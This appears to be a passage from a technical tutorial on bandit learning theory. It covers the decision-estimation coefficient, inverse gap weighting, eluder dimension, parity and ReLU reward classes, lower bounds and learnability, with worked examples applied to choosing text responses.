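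The learner does not need to solve the game exactly. If a simpler rule for choosing p keeps the value below a known bound, the regret guarantee holds with that bound in place of the DEC. Foster and Rakhlin say that such a rule "certifies" the bound, and they use such rules for most classes.

### Inverse gap weighting for K actions

For K unrelated actions, we can solve the game exactly. Let F contain all functions on the K actions, and suppose that the adversary has decided which action a′ will be the best. For a given p, the adversary's optimal function lowers the estimated reward of every action by 1/(2γ), and then raises that of a′ by 1/(2γp(a′)). The change is largest if the learner rarely takes a′, since errors there cost the adversary little. The value of the game becomes

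f̂(a′) − E_{a∼p} [f̂(a)] + 1/(4γp(a′)) − 1/(4γ).

If we average this over a′ drawn from p, the first two terms cancel and the third averages to K/(4γ). The adversary can do at least as well as this average, so no p achieves less than (K − 1)/(4γ).

The learner can achieve exactly this value by making the expression the same for every a′. The solution is inverse gap weighting,

p(a) = 1 / ( λ + 4γ (f̂(â) − f̂(a)) ),

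where â is the action with the highest estimated reward and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose three actions have estimated rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. With γ = 10, the learner takes them with probabilities of about 76%, 19% and 5%. With γ = 100, these become 97%, 2.4% and 0.5%. It keeps trying actions that look bad, but less often the worse they look.

With D = (K − 1)/4, the regret of E2D is at most √((K − 1) · T · Est). Like the eluder bound, this bound is not tight for completely unrelated actions, where Est can be of order K. It is useful when F relates the rewards well enough to keep log |F| small, but each action must still be explored separately.

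### Linear rewards

For linear rewards with d features, the DEC is at most d/(4γ). Foster and Rakhlin describe a rule that certifies this. Let φ̄ be the mean feature vector under p, and C the covariance matrix of the features. The learner chooses p to maximise

E_{a∼p} [f̂(a)] + (1/(4γ)) log det C.

The first term favours actions with high estimated rewards. The second favours distributions whose features vary in all d directions, and it falls without limit if the distribution leaves any direction unexplored.

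To see why this works, consider moving a little probability from p to a single action a. At the maximum, this cannot increase the objective. Taking the derivative gives, for every a,

f̂(a) + (1/(4γ)) (φ(a) − φ̄)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(a) − φ̄) ≤ E_{a′∼p} [f̂(a′)] + d/(4γ).

If the adversary chooses a function f whose weights differ from those of f̂ by a vector w, the regret rises by ⟨w, φ(a_f) − φ̄⟩, but the learner gets a credit of at least γ wᵀCw. After subtracting the credit, the adversary gains at most (1/(4γ)) (φ(a_f) − φ̄)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(a_f) − φ̄). We then add the regret under f̂, which is f̂(a_f) − E_{a′∼p} [f̂(a′)], and apply the inequality with a = a_f to bound the total by d/(4γ).

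This value is the best possible up to a constant. E2D then has regret of order √(dT log |F|), which improves on the eluder bound by a factor of √(log T).

Foster and colleagues also derive a bound of order √(dT log K) for linear rewards with K actions, so log K can replace log |F|. For the roughly 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, log K is only about 1,080. A learner with one prompt only has to identify the best response, which can take less information than identifying the whole reward function. Finding the right distribution over all those responses is still computationally hard, and the regret bound does not measure that difficulty.

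### The DEC of the cheating code

For the cheating code, the DEC is of order log₂ K / γ. When f̂ is in the class, the learner achieves this by taking the best action according to f̂ with probability 1 − ε and a random code action with probability ε. The adversary then has two options.

If f has the same best action as f̂, the learner incurs regret only when it takes a code action. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the expected regret is at most 2ε. Subtracting the credit for information can only lower the value.

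If f has a different best action, the regret may be as large as 2. But the two best actions have different numbers, so at least one binary digit differs, and the rewards of the corresponding code action under f and f̂ differ by 1. The learner takes this code action with probability ε/log₂ K. The value of the game is therefore at most

2 − γε/log₂ K.

Setting ε = 2 log₂ K / γ reduces this to 0, and the bound for the other case becomes 4 log₂ K / γ. If γ is so small that ε would exceed 1, this bound is larger than 2 and holds trivially. For K = 1,024 and γ = 1,000, the learner takes code actions 2% of the time and the DEC is at most 0.04. Without the code actions, the DEC would be about 0.26. Foster and Rakhlin note that a slightly different distribution gives a bound of the same order when f̂ is an average of functions.

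The standard regret bound for E2D is of order √(log₂ K · T · log |F|), which is weaker than the code reader's regret. Suppose the best ordinary action has reward 1 and the others have reward 1/2, which gives a needle class with a code. Then log |F| = log K, and over 10,000 rounds the bound is about 830, ignoring constants. If the ordinary rewards can be anything, log |F| is at least of order K and the bound is vacuous. The analysis accounts for estimating all the ordinary rewards, although the learner needs only the ten digits of the code.

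*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) removes the √T with a variant of the DEC that also gives sharper lower bounds on regret. In this variant, the adversary can only choose functions whose expected squared difference from f̂ is at most about log |F|/T, whereas the original DEC subtracts a multiple of that difference from the regret. To rule out every function with a different code, the learner has to take code actions with probability of order log₂ K · log |F|/T. Over T rounds, this adds about log₂ K · log |F| to the regret.

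### Lipschitz rewards

The DEC does not always fall like 1/γ. Suppose we only know that similar actions have similar rewards. Formally, let F contain all 1-Lipschitz functions with values between 0 and 1, meaning that the rewards of two actions differ by at most the distance between them. Suppose also that we can choose ε^(−d) actions so that every action is within distance ε of one of them, as is roughly the case in a d-dimensional space.

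The learner can pick such a set of actions and apply inverse gap weighting to it. The best action in the set is worse than the best action overall by at most ε, and the set has at most ε^(−d) members. So the DEC is at most

ε + ε^(−d)/γ.

A smaller ε shrinks the first term but requires more actions. Setting ε = γ^(−1/(d+1)) balances the two terms and gives a DEC of at most 2γ^(−1/(d+1)). Foster and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

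Ignoring the estimation term, the regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), or T^(−1/(d+2)) per round. Reaching an average regret of 0.1 therefore takes about 10^(d+2) rounds, which is 10,000 for d = 2 and 10^12 for d = 10. Vector representations of text often have hundreds of dimensions, so we cannot expect a learner to find good responses if we assume only that the reward varies smoothly with such a representation.

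### How the DEC relates to the eluder dimension

A small eluder dimension always implies a small DEC. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ ≥ e, Foster and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that

dec_γ(F) ≲ min_{ε>0} { ε + Edim(F, ε) · log²γ / γ }.

Apart from logarithms, E2D therefore matches the regret bound for optimism whenever the eluder dimension is small.

The proof uses a Bayesian version of the game, in which the adversary announces a prior over F before the learner chooses p. Under mild conditions, changing the order of moves does not change the value. So to bound the DEC, it is enough to find a good response to each prior. Posterior sampling is good enough if the eluder dimension is small, but for some priors a learner can do much better. One option, proposed in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, is information-directed sampling, which minimises the squared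 expected regret per unit of information about the best action. If the learner can always keep this ratio below I, a version of the DEC that measures information in the same way is at most I/(4γ).

A small DEC does not imply a small eluder dimension, so the converse of the inequality fails. The cheating code has an eluder dimension of at least K − 1, because the ordinary actions alone form a sequence of that length. Adding informative actions can reduce the DEC, because the learner can choose to take them, but it can never reduce the eluder dimension, because every sequence of the original actions remains valid. The class of concave rewards also has a small DEC and a very large eluder dimension.

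Some of the gap comes from the worst-case order of actions in the eluder dimension. Foster and colleagues also bound the DEC using the star number, which does not depend on order. The star number is the size of the largest set of actions such that, for each action, some function differs from the truth by more than ε on that action but nearly matches it on all the others. The eluder dimension requires a near match only on the earlier actions. The star number is never larger than the eluder dimension and can be arbitrarily smaller, but the DEC bound contains its square, so this bound is not always better than the one based on the eluder dimension. The star number does not help with the cheating code, because a function can still be wrong on any one ordinary action without being wrong on the other ordinary actions.

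### Generalising across prompts and across responses

E2D extends to contexts with one change. In each round, the learner sees a prompt x_t and solves the game for that prompt only. Writing F(x, ·) for the functions of the response that remain when we fix the prompt x, the regret satisfies

Regret(T) ≤ max_x dec_γ(F(x, ·)) · T + γ · Est.

The same proof works, and the prompts can arrive in any order. The DEC has to be small for each prompt separately, however different the prompts are from each other. Relating the rewards on different prompts is a prediction problem, and its difficulty affects the bound only through Est.

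An example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are a million prompts with two responses each. Every response has reward 1/2, except the second response to one unknown prompt, which has reward 1. For each prompt, the DEC is at most 1/(4γ). The class has a million functions, so log |F| is about 14, and over 10,000 rounds the regret is at most of order 370 for any sequence of prompts. The learner doesn't have to search for the special prompt, because not knowing about it adds no regret if it never arrives. Now suppose there is only one prompt, with a million responses, and one unknown response has reward 1 while the rest have reward 1/2. The class again has a million functions, but the regret is close to 5,000.

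The eluder dimension is about a million in both problems, so it does not distinguish them. Optimism can also fail when there are contexts. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, point to a known example with a general function class in which optimism does not achieve sublinear regret.

With K possible responses, contextual E2D amounts to inverse gap weighting on the estimated rewards for the current prompt. This is the SquareCB algorithm from *Beyond UCB* (2020), which achieves the regret of order √(KT log |F|) mentioned earlier. Each round takes one call to the prediction method plus a number of steps proportional to K. Companies already use SquareCB or its weighting rule when the number of actions is manageable, and Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the documented cases. For free-form text, K is too large for the regret bound to be useful or the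 computation to be practical.

To replace K, the rewards for each prompt need some structure across responses. One possibility is

f(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), g(x)⟩,

where φ is a fixed feature map and g, which could be a neural network, turns each prompt into d weights. The weights can depend on the prompt in a complicated way. For any single prompt the rewards are linear, so the DEC is of order d/γ and the regret is of order √(dT log |F|). This is much more flexible than using the same weights θ for all prompts. But the exploration cost and the estimation cost multiply. With d = 100 and the earlier limit of 1.1 × 10^10 on log |F| for a billion-parameter network, the bound only becomes informative after about 10^12 rounds. In practice, such a network may be much easier to estimate than the count of its possible parameter values suggests.

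Updating a large model after every response would also take a lot of computation. Qin and Zhang show that this is unnecessary if the prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Their algorithm fits the reward model to batches of past data, and the number of fits grows only like log T. It chooses responses using a close relative of the DEC, which similarly balances high estimated rewards against informative responses. Any distribution that certifies a small value for their coefficient also certifies a small DEC. For K responses or linear rewards, the regret is of the same order as if the model were updated every round, up to logarithmic factors.

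## Parity functions and a single ReLU neuron

For linear rewards, the eluder dimension is roughly the number of weights. In other classes, it can be far smaller than the number of features a linear description needs, or far larger than the number of parameters. Parity functions on 20 bits have an eluder dimension of 20, but any linear or generalised linear description of them needs at least 1,023 features. A single ReLU neuron with 21 parameters has an eluder dimension of more than a million.

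### Parities

Let each action be a string of d bits. An unknown set S of positions determines the reward, which is +1 if the string has an even number of ones in those positions and −1 if the number is odd. There are 2^d strings and 2^d possible sets. Flipping the bit at any position in S changes the sign of the reward, so similar actions can have opposite rewards.

The rewards are nevertheless closely related. If we add two strings bit by bit modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0, the reward of the sum is the product of their rewards. If 110 and 011 both have reward −1, for example, their sum 101 must have reward +1, and the learner can infer this without trying 101.

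Li and colleagues give a short proof that the eluder dimension is at most d at every scale. Two parities that differ on an action differ by 2 there, so at any scale below 2, a parity that nearly fits the true parity on the earlier actions must fit it exactly. It then also fits on every sum of those actions modulo 2. The parity can therefore be wrong on a new action only if that action is linearly independent of the earlier ones modulo 2. Strings of d bits allow at most d independent actions. The d strings with a single 1 reach this limit, so for scales below 2 the dimension is exactly d.

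As a plain bandit problem, this class is trivial, because the all-zero string has reward +1 for every S. It is no longer trivial if a context fixes some of the bits and the learner chooses the rest. Without noise, an optimistic learner picks a string that has reward +1 under some parity consistent with the data. If the reward is −1, the string was independent of all earlier ones. This can happen at most d times, so with 20 bits the total regret is at most 40, whatever the contexts. A needle class with the same number of actions and functions, 2^20 of each, has an eluder dimension of about a million.

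### Generalised rank

An ordinary linear description of the parities needs 2^d features. In a table of the rewards with a row for each set S and a column for each string, any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. The rows are therefore orthogonal, so fewer features cannot produce all of them.

We could hope to save features by passing the linear score through a curve. Li and colleagues define the generalised rank of a class, for a curve σ, as the smallest number of features for which we can write every function as

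f(a) = σ(⟨w_f, φ(a)⟩),

with a bound on the lengths of the weight vectors w_f and the feature vectors φ(a). For parities this number is at least 2^(d/2) − 1, for every feature map and every continuous curve that never decreases. Such a curve crosses zero at some score, so the sign of the reward depends only on whether the score lies above or below that point. One extra feature can absorb the crossing point, and a plane through the origin then separates the +1s from the −1s. Li and colleagues apply a 2002 theorem by Forster, which implies that for a table of N orthogonal rows of ±1s, this takes at least √N dimensions. Here N = 2^d. With 20 bits, the generalised rank is at least 1,023 and the ordinary rank is 1,048,576.

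Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, concludes from separations of this kind that guarantees based on the eluder dimension apply far beyond generalised linear models. This is true, but the two known examples are unusual and don't look much like rewards that someone would want to maximise. Parities are still linear, but in arithmetic modulo 2. The other example is a random construction with N actions and N functions. Its generalised rank increases without limit as N grows, while its eluder dimension stays at 4 if the true function is the constant 1. Li and colleagues conjecture that some class has this property whichever of its functions is the true one.

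### A million surprises from 21 parameters

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes relu(z) = max(z, 0), and many neural networks consist largely of such units. Consider the rewards that a single one can produce,

f(a) = relu(⟨θ, a⟩ + b),

where the actions are vectors in d dimensions with length at most 1, and the weights θ and the bias b satisfy ‖θ‖² + b² ≤ R². There are d + 1 parameters, and the generalised rank with σ = relu is at most d + 1. If σ had a slope between μ > 0 and L everywhere, the eluder dimension would be at most of order (L/μ)² times the generalised rank, up to a logarithm. The ReLU has slope zero for negative scores, so this bound does not apply.

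In fact the eluder dimension is exponential in d. The proof by Li and colleagues packs many narrow peaks onto a sphere. Take R = 2, let the true function be zero everywhere, and for each unit vector u define

f_u(a) = √2 · relu(⟨u, a⟩ − (1 − ε)).

1. The weights and bias of f_u are within the limit R = 2.
2. At a = u, the reward is √2 ε, so f_u is wrong by more than ε there.
3. For another unit vector v, ⟨u, v⟩ = 1 − ‖u − v‖²/2. If v is at least √(2ε) away from u, this is at most 1 − ε, so f_u(v) = 0 and f_u is exactly right on v.
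4. Any set of unit vectors that are all at least √(2ε) apart is therefore a valid eluder sequence, in any order.

It remains to count how many such vectors fit on the sphere. Li and colleagues use a standard packing estimate, which for general R gives an eluder dimension of at least

(R/4ε)^(d/2).

With d = 20, R = 2 and ε = 1/8, this is 4^10 = 1,048,576. We can check the figure by adding vectors at a distance of at least √(2ε) = 1/2 from all the others until no more fit. Every point on the sphere is then within 1/2 of some chosen vector. In 20 dimensions, the points within 1/2 of a given vector make up only about one part in 9.5 million of the sphere, so there must be at least 9.5 million vectors. For very small ε, the packing argument strictly gives an exponent of (d − 1)/2, because the surface of a ball has one dimension fewer than the ball. The growth is exponential in d either way, which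 Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) proved independently in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*.

### Peaks are as hard as needles

The large eluder dimension of these narrow peaks reflects a real difficulty. Suppose f_u is the true reward, with d = 20 and ε = 1/8, and u is equally likely to point in any direction. An action a earns a positive reward only if ⟨u, a⟩ > 7/8, which has a probability of at most one in 9.5 million for any a. The learner sees only zeros until it hits the peak, so it needs more than 4.7 million tries for an even chance of hitting it, even though the rewards have no noise and the learner knows the peak's height and width. In 40 dimensions, the chance per try falls to about one in 27 trillion.

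The DEC is also high, even though it accounts for the information the learner gains. When the estimate is zero everywhere, d = 20 and γ = 1,000, the argument used for the needle class shows that the DEC is at least 0.177, which equals the full height of the peak to three digits. Foster and colleagues show that for large d, every algorithm has regret of at least order min(e^(cd), T) for some constant c > 0.

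Dong and colleagues state that finding the maximum to within ε takes at least on the order of ε^(−(d−2)) tries. Their proof places the peaks ε apart, but each peak has a radius of about √(2ε), so neighbouring peaks overlap and one try can test many of them. If the peaks are far enough apart to be disjoint, the argument gives an exponent about half as large, so the number of tries is still exponential in d.

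### Dips with the same eluder dimension

Negating every reward changes f_u to −f_u and turns the narrow peak into a narrow dip. The eluder dimension depends only on the differences between functions, and negation doesn't change their sizes, so it is still at least 9.5 million in 20 dimensions.

But the learner now has nothing to search for, because the action a = 0, at the centre of the ball, has reward 0 under every dip, and no action ever has a higher reward. A learner that always plays a = 0 therefore has no regret. Even a learner that picks random points on the sphere would land in the dip only about once in 9.5 million rounds.

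Dips can also be wide. If b is positive, −relu(⟨θ, a⟩ + b) is negative at the centre, and the learner has to find a direction in which the reward improves. This is still much easier than finding a peak because all these rewards are concave, so on the line between two actions, the reward never falls below the straight line joining their values. If a distant action is much better than the current one, the reward therefore has to start improving along the way.

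Lattimore's *Minimax Regret for Bandit Convex Optimisation of Ridge Functions* (2021) turns this into a regret bound for losses that are convex functions of ⟨θ, a⟩, where θ is an unknown direction. Up to sign and scale, the dips are a special case. Suppose the smallest true loss is Δ below the smallest loss under the learner's estimate. Lattimore considers actions spread out in all directions, at several levels of estimated loss slightly above the smallest. The number of levels grows only like log T. Either at one of these levels or at the estimated best action, the root-mean-square error of the estimate is at least Δ/(16√d), apart from a term that vanishes as T grows. In 20 dimensions this is about Δ/72, which the learner can detect with a moderate number of noisy observations. By contrast, a peak of height Δ may cause no error on the actions that the learner tries.

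The resulting regret is at most of order d√T log T, almost the same as for linear rewards. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes a version of the linear one. The proof does not give an efficient algorithm, so the bound concerns only how much data the learner needs.

For general concave rewards that also satisfy a Lipschitz condition, Foster and colleagues derive a DEC of order d⁴/γ, up to logarithms, from an earlier result by Lattimore. The regret is then of order d^2.5 √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this regret bound becomes informative after d⁵ rounds, or 3.2 million for d = 20. Going from 20 to 40 dimensions multiplies that number by 32, but it multiplies the number of tries needed to find a narrow peak by almost three million.

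### A neuron without a bias

A large eluder dimension can also be misleading for rewards that are not concave. Without the bias, the reward on the same ball is f(a) = relu(⟨θ, a⟩). Since relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, subtracting the reward of −a from the reward of a gives ⟨θ, a⟩. If there is no noise, a learner can therefore find all 20 weights in 40 tries by testing one action in each direction along each axis.

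The eluder dimension is nevertheless more than four million at ε = 1/8 and R = 2. This is because the first weight acts as a bias on actions whose first coordinate is 1/√2, so the neuron can again form narrow peaks in the remaining 19 dimensions. A learner restricted to these actions would face the needle problem, but one with access to the whole ball can avoid it. As in the cheating code, the eluder dimension does not account for how the other actions help the learner.

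### Stars and thresholds

When rewards take only two values, a long eluder sequence can be built in two basic ways. One is a star, the structure measured by the star number, in which each function is wrong only on its own action. The needle class and the packed peaks have this form.

In a threshold sequence, each function is right on all earlier actions and wrong on its own action and all later ones. The threshold dimension is the length of the longest such sequence. Suppose the actions are responses of 1 to n words and the reward is 1 for every response of at least i words, for some unknown i. If the true reward is always 0, the learner can try the responses from shortest to longest and wrongly expect a reward each time. The threshold dimension and the eluder dimension are both n, but the star number is only 2. The difficulty comes entirely from the order in which the learner tries the responses.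 If some response earns a reward, a learner that chooses its own lengths can find the threshold by binary search in about log₂ n tries.

Li and colleagues prove that for two-valued classes, the eluder dimension is finite exactly when both the star number and the threshold dimension are. If M is the larger of the two,

M ≤ eluder dimension ≤ 4^M.

The lower bound holds because stars and threshold sequences are both eluder sequences. For the upper bound, take an eluder sequence a_1, …, a_m with functions f_1, …, f_m. For each i < j, draw a line between a_i and a_j, coloured red if f_i is right on a_j and blue if it is wrong. By Ramsey's theorem, if m is at least 4^k, some k of the actions have only red lines or only blue lines between them. These k actions form a star if the lines are red and a threshold sequence if they are blue.

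The star number determines how many labels a learner may need if it can choose which examples to have labelled. A class has finite threshold dimension exactly when a learner can predict labels with a bounded number of mistakes when an adversary picks the examples. A class with finite eluder dimension must therefore be easy to learn in both settings.

But the theorem is much more useful for determining whether the eluder dimension is finite than for estimating its size. An eluder sequence of a million actions guarantees a star or threshold sequence of only nine. Li and colleagues use a random construction to show that the gap can be exponential, since some classes have an eluder dimension of N while the star number and threshold dimension are at most of order log N. For real-valued rewards, the upper bound fails under the natural definition of the threshold dimension, because a function can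 be wrong by slightly more than ε on its own action and by 0.99ε on all later ones, which fits neither pattern.

Another measure, the disagreement coefficient, depends on how the learner samples its actions. It is large if the learner often samples actions where some function is far from the truth despite fitting it well on average. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) restates that the eluder dimension and the square of the star number each bound the coefficient from above, up to constants. If the learner samples from only K actions, the coefficient is at most K, even if functions in the class can peak at millions of other actions.

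### Neural reward functions

Any network that can reproduce a single ReLU neuron with a bias has an eluder dimension at least as large as the neuron's. For 4,000 features, R = 2 and ε = 1/8, the lower bound is about 10^1,204. The eluder dimension cannot exceed the number of actions, and there are only about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound cannot hold when those responses are the actions. The packing argument assumes that every vector in the ball is an action, whereas the feature vectors of real responses may be much less spread out. Even so, the bound gives us no reason to expect a useful regret guarantee from the eluder dimension of a neural network.

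It also does not show that learning is impossible, since the number is the same for dips that a learner can avoid without exploring. Learning is hard for any algorithm if the class contains narrow peaks that a learner cannot detect using actions away from them.

Dong and colleagues give an example in which even a simple true reward does not help. The actions are unit vectors, and the possible rewards are

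(1/64) ⟨θ_1, a⟩ + α · relu(⟨θ_2, a⟩ − 31/32), with α between 0 and 1.

A small two-layer network can compute all of these. Suppose α = 0, so the true reward is linear and never exceeds 1/64. With α = 1, the second term could add as much as 1/32, so an optimistic learner spends a number of rounds exponential in d searching for a peak that does not exist. Dong and colleagues present this as a failure of optimism. However, any learner that is guaranteed to find the peak when there is one must search similarly when there is none, because the observations are the same until the learner hits the peak.

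They therefore aim only to do as well as the worst approximate local maximum of the reward. Their algorithm, ViOlin, fits a model to the rewards and their slopes and curvature, then takes the action that the model rates highest. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, its regret against this target is of order T^(3/4), with only a logarithmic dependence on d. This works because such networks are easy to estimate, even though their eluder dimension can be exponential. If the output weights are all negative and the activation is convex and increasing, the reward is concave, and the guarantee also holds against the best action overall.

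ViOlin requires noiseless rewards and measures slopes by trying actions that are arbitrarily close together, a method with no direct equivalent for texts. Its weaker target, a local maximum, also leaves out the hard case of finding a narrow peak. The reward is flat around such a peak, and every flat point counts as a local maximum, so a learner can meet the target without ever finding the peak.

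## Lower bounds and classes that no dimension classifies

A small DEC guarantees low regret for E2D. In 2023, Foster and colleagues proved that, up to logarithms, a large DEC rules out low regret for every algorithm. Their result uses the variant of the DEC that removes the √T from the regret bound for the cheating code. The lower bound does not include estimation error, which is unbounded for some infinite classes, so a class can have a small DEC even though no algorithm can learn it.

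### The constrained DEC

The constrained DEC replaces the adversary's charge for differences between the true function f and the estimate f̂ with a hard limit on them:

cdec_ε(F, f̂) = min_p max_{f ∈ F} { E_{a∼p} [f(a_f) − f(a)] : E_{a∼p} [(f(a) − f̂(a))²] ≤ ε² }.

The squared difference suits rewards with Gaussian noise. For general reward distributions, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions.

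We write cdec_ε(F) for the value at the worst f̂ among all averages of functions in F, where the adversary may also choose f̂ itself. Without that option, the learner could explore so heavily that no function in F met the constraint, and the value would be zero. Adding f̂ means that the learner incurs regret under f̂ for this exploration.

If the original DEC is at most D/γ, the constrained DEC is at most of order ε√D. This gives ε√K for K unrelated actions and ε√d for linear rewards with d features.

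### A lower bound for every algorithm

Foster and colleagues prove two bounds, which hold under mild conditions and up to logarithms. For every algorithm, some function in F leads to a regret of at least order

cdec_ε(F) · T, with ε ≈ 1/√T.

An extension of E2D achieves a regret of at most order

cdec_ε(F) · T, with ε ≈ √(log |F| / T).

The lower bound is of order √(KT) for K unrelated actions. For Lipschitz rewards in d dimensions it is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), so the slow rate found earlier is unavoidable.

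For example, in the needle class with f̂ equal to 1/2 everywhere, the adversary again makes the learner's least likely action the needle. The expected squared difference is then at most 1/(4K), which is within the limit ε² = 1/T as long as T ≤ 4K, and the regret is almost 1/2 per round. The lower bound therefore grows linearly with T until T is of order K, as expected.

The proof compares how an algorithm behaves under two functions that it cannot tell apart. We consider the simpler case where f̂ is in F and the noise has standard deviation 1.

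1. Run the algorithm for T rounds with f̂ as the true function, and let p be the average distribution of its actions.
2. Let f be the adversary's best reply to p. The average regret of p under f is at least δ = cdec_ε(F, f̂), but f and f̂ differ by at most ε² in expected squared reward.
3. Set ε² = 1/(4T). The KL divergence between the histories that the algorithm sees under f̂ and under f is half the total expected squared difference, so it is at most 1/8. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability differs by more than 1/4 between the two cases.
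4. If the algorithm has low regret under f̂, most of its actions have rewards close to the maximum of f̂. Their rewards under f are nearly the same, so the best action under f must be better by about δ. When f is true, the algorithm still takes these actions much of the time, and its regret is of order δT.

The last step requires δ to be well above ε, since otherwise the small differences between f and f̂ could account for all of δ. When f̂ is an average outside F, low regret on F does not imply low regret under f̂. Foster and colleagues handle this case by showing that an algorithm with regret R on F can be turned into one with regret of order R log T on both F and f̂.

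### The missing estimation cost

The upper and lower bounds differ only in the value of ε. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) expresses this gap in terms of the number of rounds. Let T_DEC(F) be the smallest value of 1/ε² for which cdec_ε(F) is at most Δ. A learner needs between about T_DEC(F) and about T_DEC(F) · log |F| rounds to bring the average regret down to Δ.

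For linear rewards, T_DEC is of order d/Δ², but the true number of rounds is of order d²/Δ². With 100 features and Δ = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 1,000,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The lower bound is too small because it accounts only for the difficulty of telling two functions apart, but a learner has to find the right one among a number of candidates that grows exponentially with d.

For other problems, the upper bound is the loose one. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits*, study rewards that apply a known curve to ⟨θ, a⟩. Let the curve be the cube, so that

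f(a) = ⟨θ, a⟩³,

where θ is an unknown unit vector in d dimensions and the actions are all vectors of length at most 1. Up to logarithms, the best possible regret is

min(T, d³ + d√T).

With d = 100, regret grows linearly for about a million rounds, stays near a million until about round 100 million, and then grows like √T.

The first phase is slow because a random action has an inner product of about 1/√d = 0.1 with θ, which gives a reward of 0.001. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the learner needs about a million tries to distinguish this reward from zero. Further progress takes fewer tries because the curve gets steeper. The k-th increase of 1/d in the squared inner product takes on the order of d³/k² tries, so the total is still of order d³. Once the inner product reaches 1/2, the learner can treat the rewards as roughly linear.

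The constrained DEC gives the right lower bound for this first phase. Let f̂ be zero everywhere, which is the average of the rewards for θ and −θ. For any p, the expected squared reward averaged over all directions θ is at most 15/d³, so the same bound holds for some particular θ, and also for −θ. Under one of the two, the learner's mean reward is at most zero, while the best action earns 1. The lower bound is therefore of order T until T reaches order d³. The upper bound has an extra factor log |F|, of order d here, which is unnecessary in this phase and keeps the bound vacuous until T reaches order d⁴. In the later, nearly linear phase, the factor is needed, because the upper bound has the right order, d√T, and the lower bound is only √(dT).

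Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that an optimistic algorithm can need order d⁴ rounds to get through the first phase, or 100 million when d = 100, if it breaks ties unfavourably. Its confidence set allows a total squared error of order d. On uninformative actions, the squared difference in reward between plausible functions is only about d^(−3) per round, so ruling many of them out takes order d⁴ rounds.

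The same lower bound applies to any algorithm whose only input is the estimates of a prediction method, when nothing is assumed about those estimates except a bound on their total error. The analysis of E2D assumes only this bound, so choosing the distributions p_t differently cannot bring the guarantee down to d³. A better proof would have to use properties of a particular prediction method, or the rewards themselves.

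### A small DEC without learnability

A class is learnable if, for every accuracy Δ > 0, there is a number of rounds after which the learner can name an action within Δ of the best one with high probability, whichever function in F is true. Every class with finitely many actions is learnable, because the learner can try each action many times. A class with infinitely many actions can be unlearnable even if its DEC is small.

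A variant of the cheating code has ordinary actions 1, 2, 3, … and a code action for every real number x between 0 and 1. The reward function f_n gives 1 to action n and 1/2 to every other ordinary action. It gives the code action for x a reward of −1 if the n-th binary digit of x is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Any two of these functions disagree at a random x with probability 1/2. The rule for the original cheating code, which occasionally takes a random code action, therefore gives a DEC of order 1/γ, as for a bandit with two actions. But each code action reveals at most one bit about n, which can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed number of rounds is enough.

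### The hitting probability

A different quantity determines which classes are learnable from noisy rewards. Suppose we have to choose a distribution p over actions before seeing any rewards. The hitting probability is the chance that a single draw from p is nearly optimal, for the best p and the worst f:

h(Δ) = max_p min_{f ∈ F} P_{a∼p} ( f(a_f) − f(a) ≤ Δ ).

For texts, a pretrained base model is a natural candidate for p. Hanneke and Wang (2024) proved that a class is learnable under arbitrary noise exactly when h(Δ) > 0 for every Δ > 0. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) discusses this result. Chen and colleagues prove the same equivalence for Gaussian noise.

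If h(Δ) is positive, the learner can draw about (1/h) log(1/δ) actions from p, so that at least one is nearly optimal with probability 1 − δ. For h = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this is about 4,600 actions. The learner then treats them as unrelated actions in an ordinary bandit. The total number of tries is of order 1/(hΔ²), up to logarithms.

For the other direction, suppose that an algorithm finds a nearly optimal action within T rounds with probability at least 1/2, whichever f is true. We replace every reward it receives with noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This run does not depend on f, so the algorithm's final action has a fixed distribution p.

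In a real run, the mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each round adds at most 1/2 to the KL divergence between the real and fake histories, for a total of at most T/2 after T rounds. An event with probability at least 1/2 in the real run therefore has probability at least e^(−T)/4 in the fake one. Hence, for every f, p selects a nearly optimal action with at least this probability, so h(Δ) ≥ e^(−T)/4.

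In the needle class with K actions, the needle is the only action within Δ of the best when Δ < 1/2. The uniform distribution picks it with probability 1/K, and no distribution does better for every needle. With infinitely many possible needles, any distribution gives some of them arbitrarily little probability, so h = 0 and the class is not learnable. The same holds for the variant of the cheating code above.

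Whether a class is learnable can depend on noise. Brukhim and colleagues describe a class with actions 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which the reward of action 0 identifies the best action. Without noise, one query of action 0 is enough to find the best action. With any amount of Gaussian noise, the class is not learnable, because action 0 has infinitely many possible mean rewards between 0 and 1, and some of these must be arbitrarily close together.

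Another class has one informative action and K others. One query is enough if the noise variance is below K^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors. With a variance of 1 and a million actions, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 queries. It uses the informative action to narrow the search to about 10,000 candidates, then tests those.

*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (2026) takes up the question of learnability for adversarial rewards.

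### The decision dimension and the DEC together

Chen and colleagues call N(Δ) = 1/h(Δ) the fractional covering number. It is also known as the decision dimension. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of rounds needed for accuracy Δ lies between

log N(2Δ) and N(Δ/2)/Δ².

These bounds are exponentially far apart, but neither can be improved using N alone. The true value is near the upper bound for K unrelated actions. For linear rewards, log N is of order d, and the true value is much closer to the lower bound.

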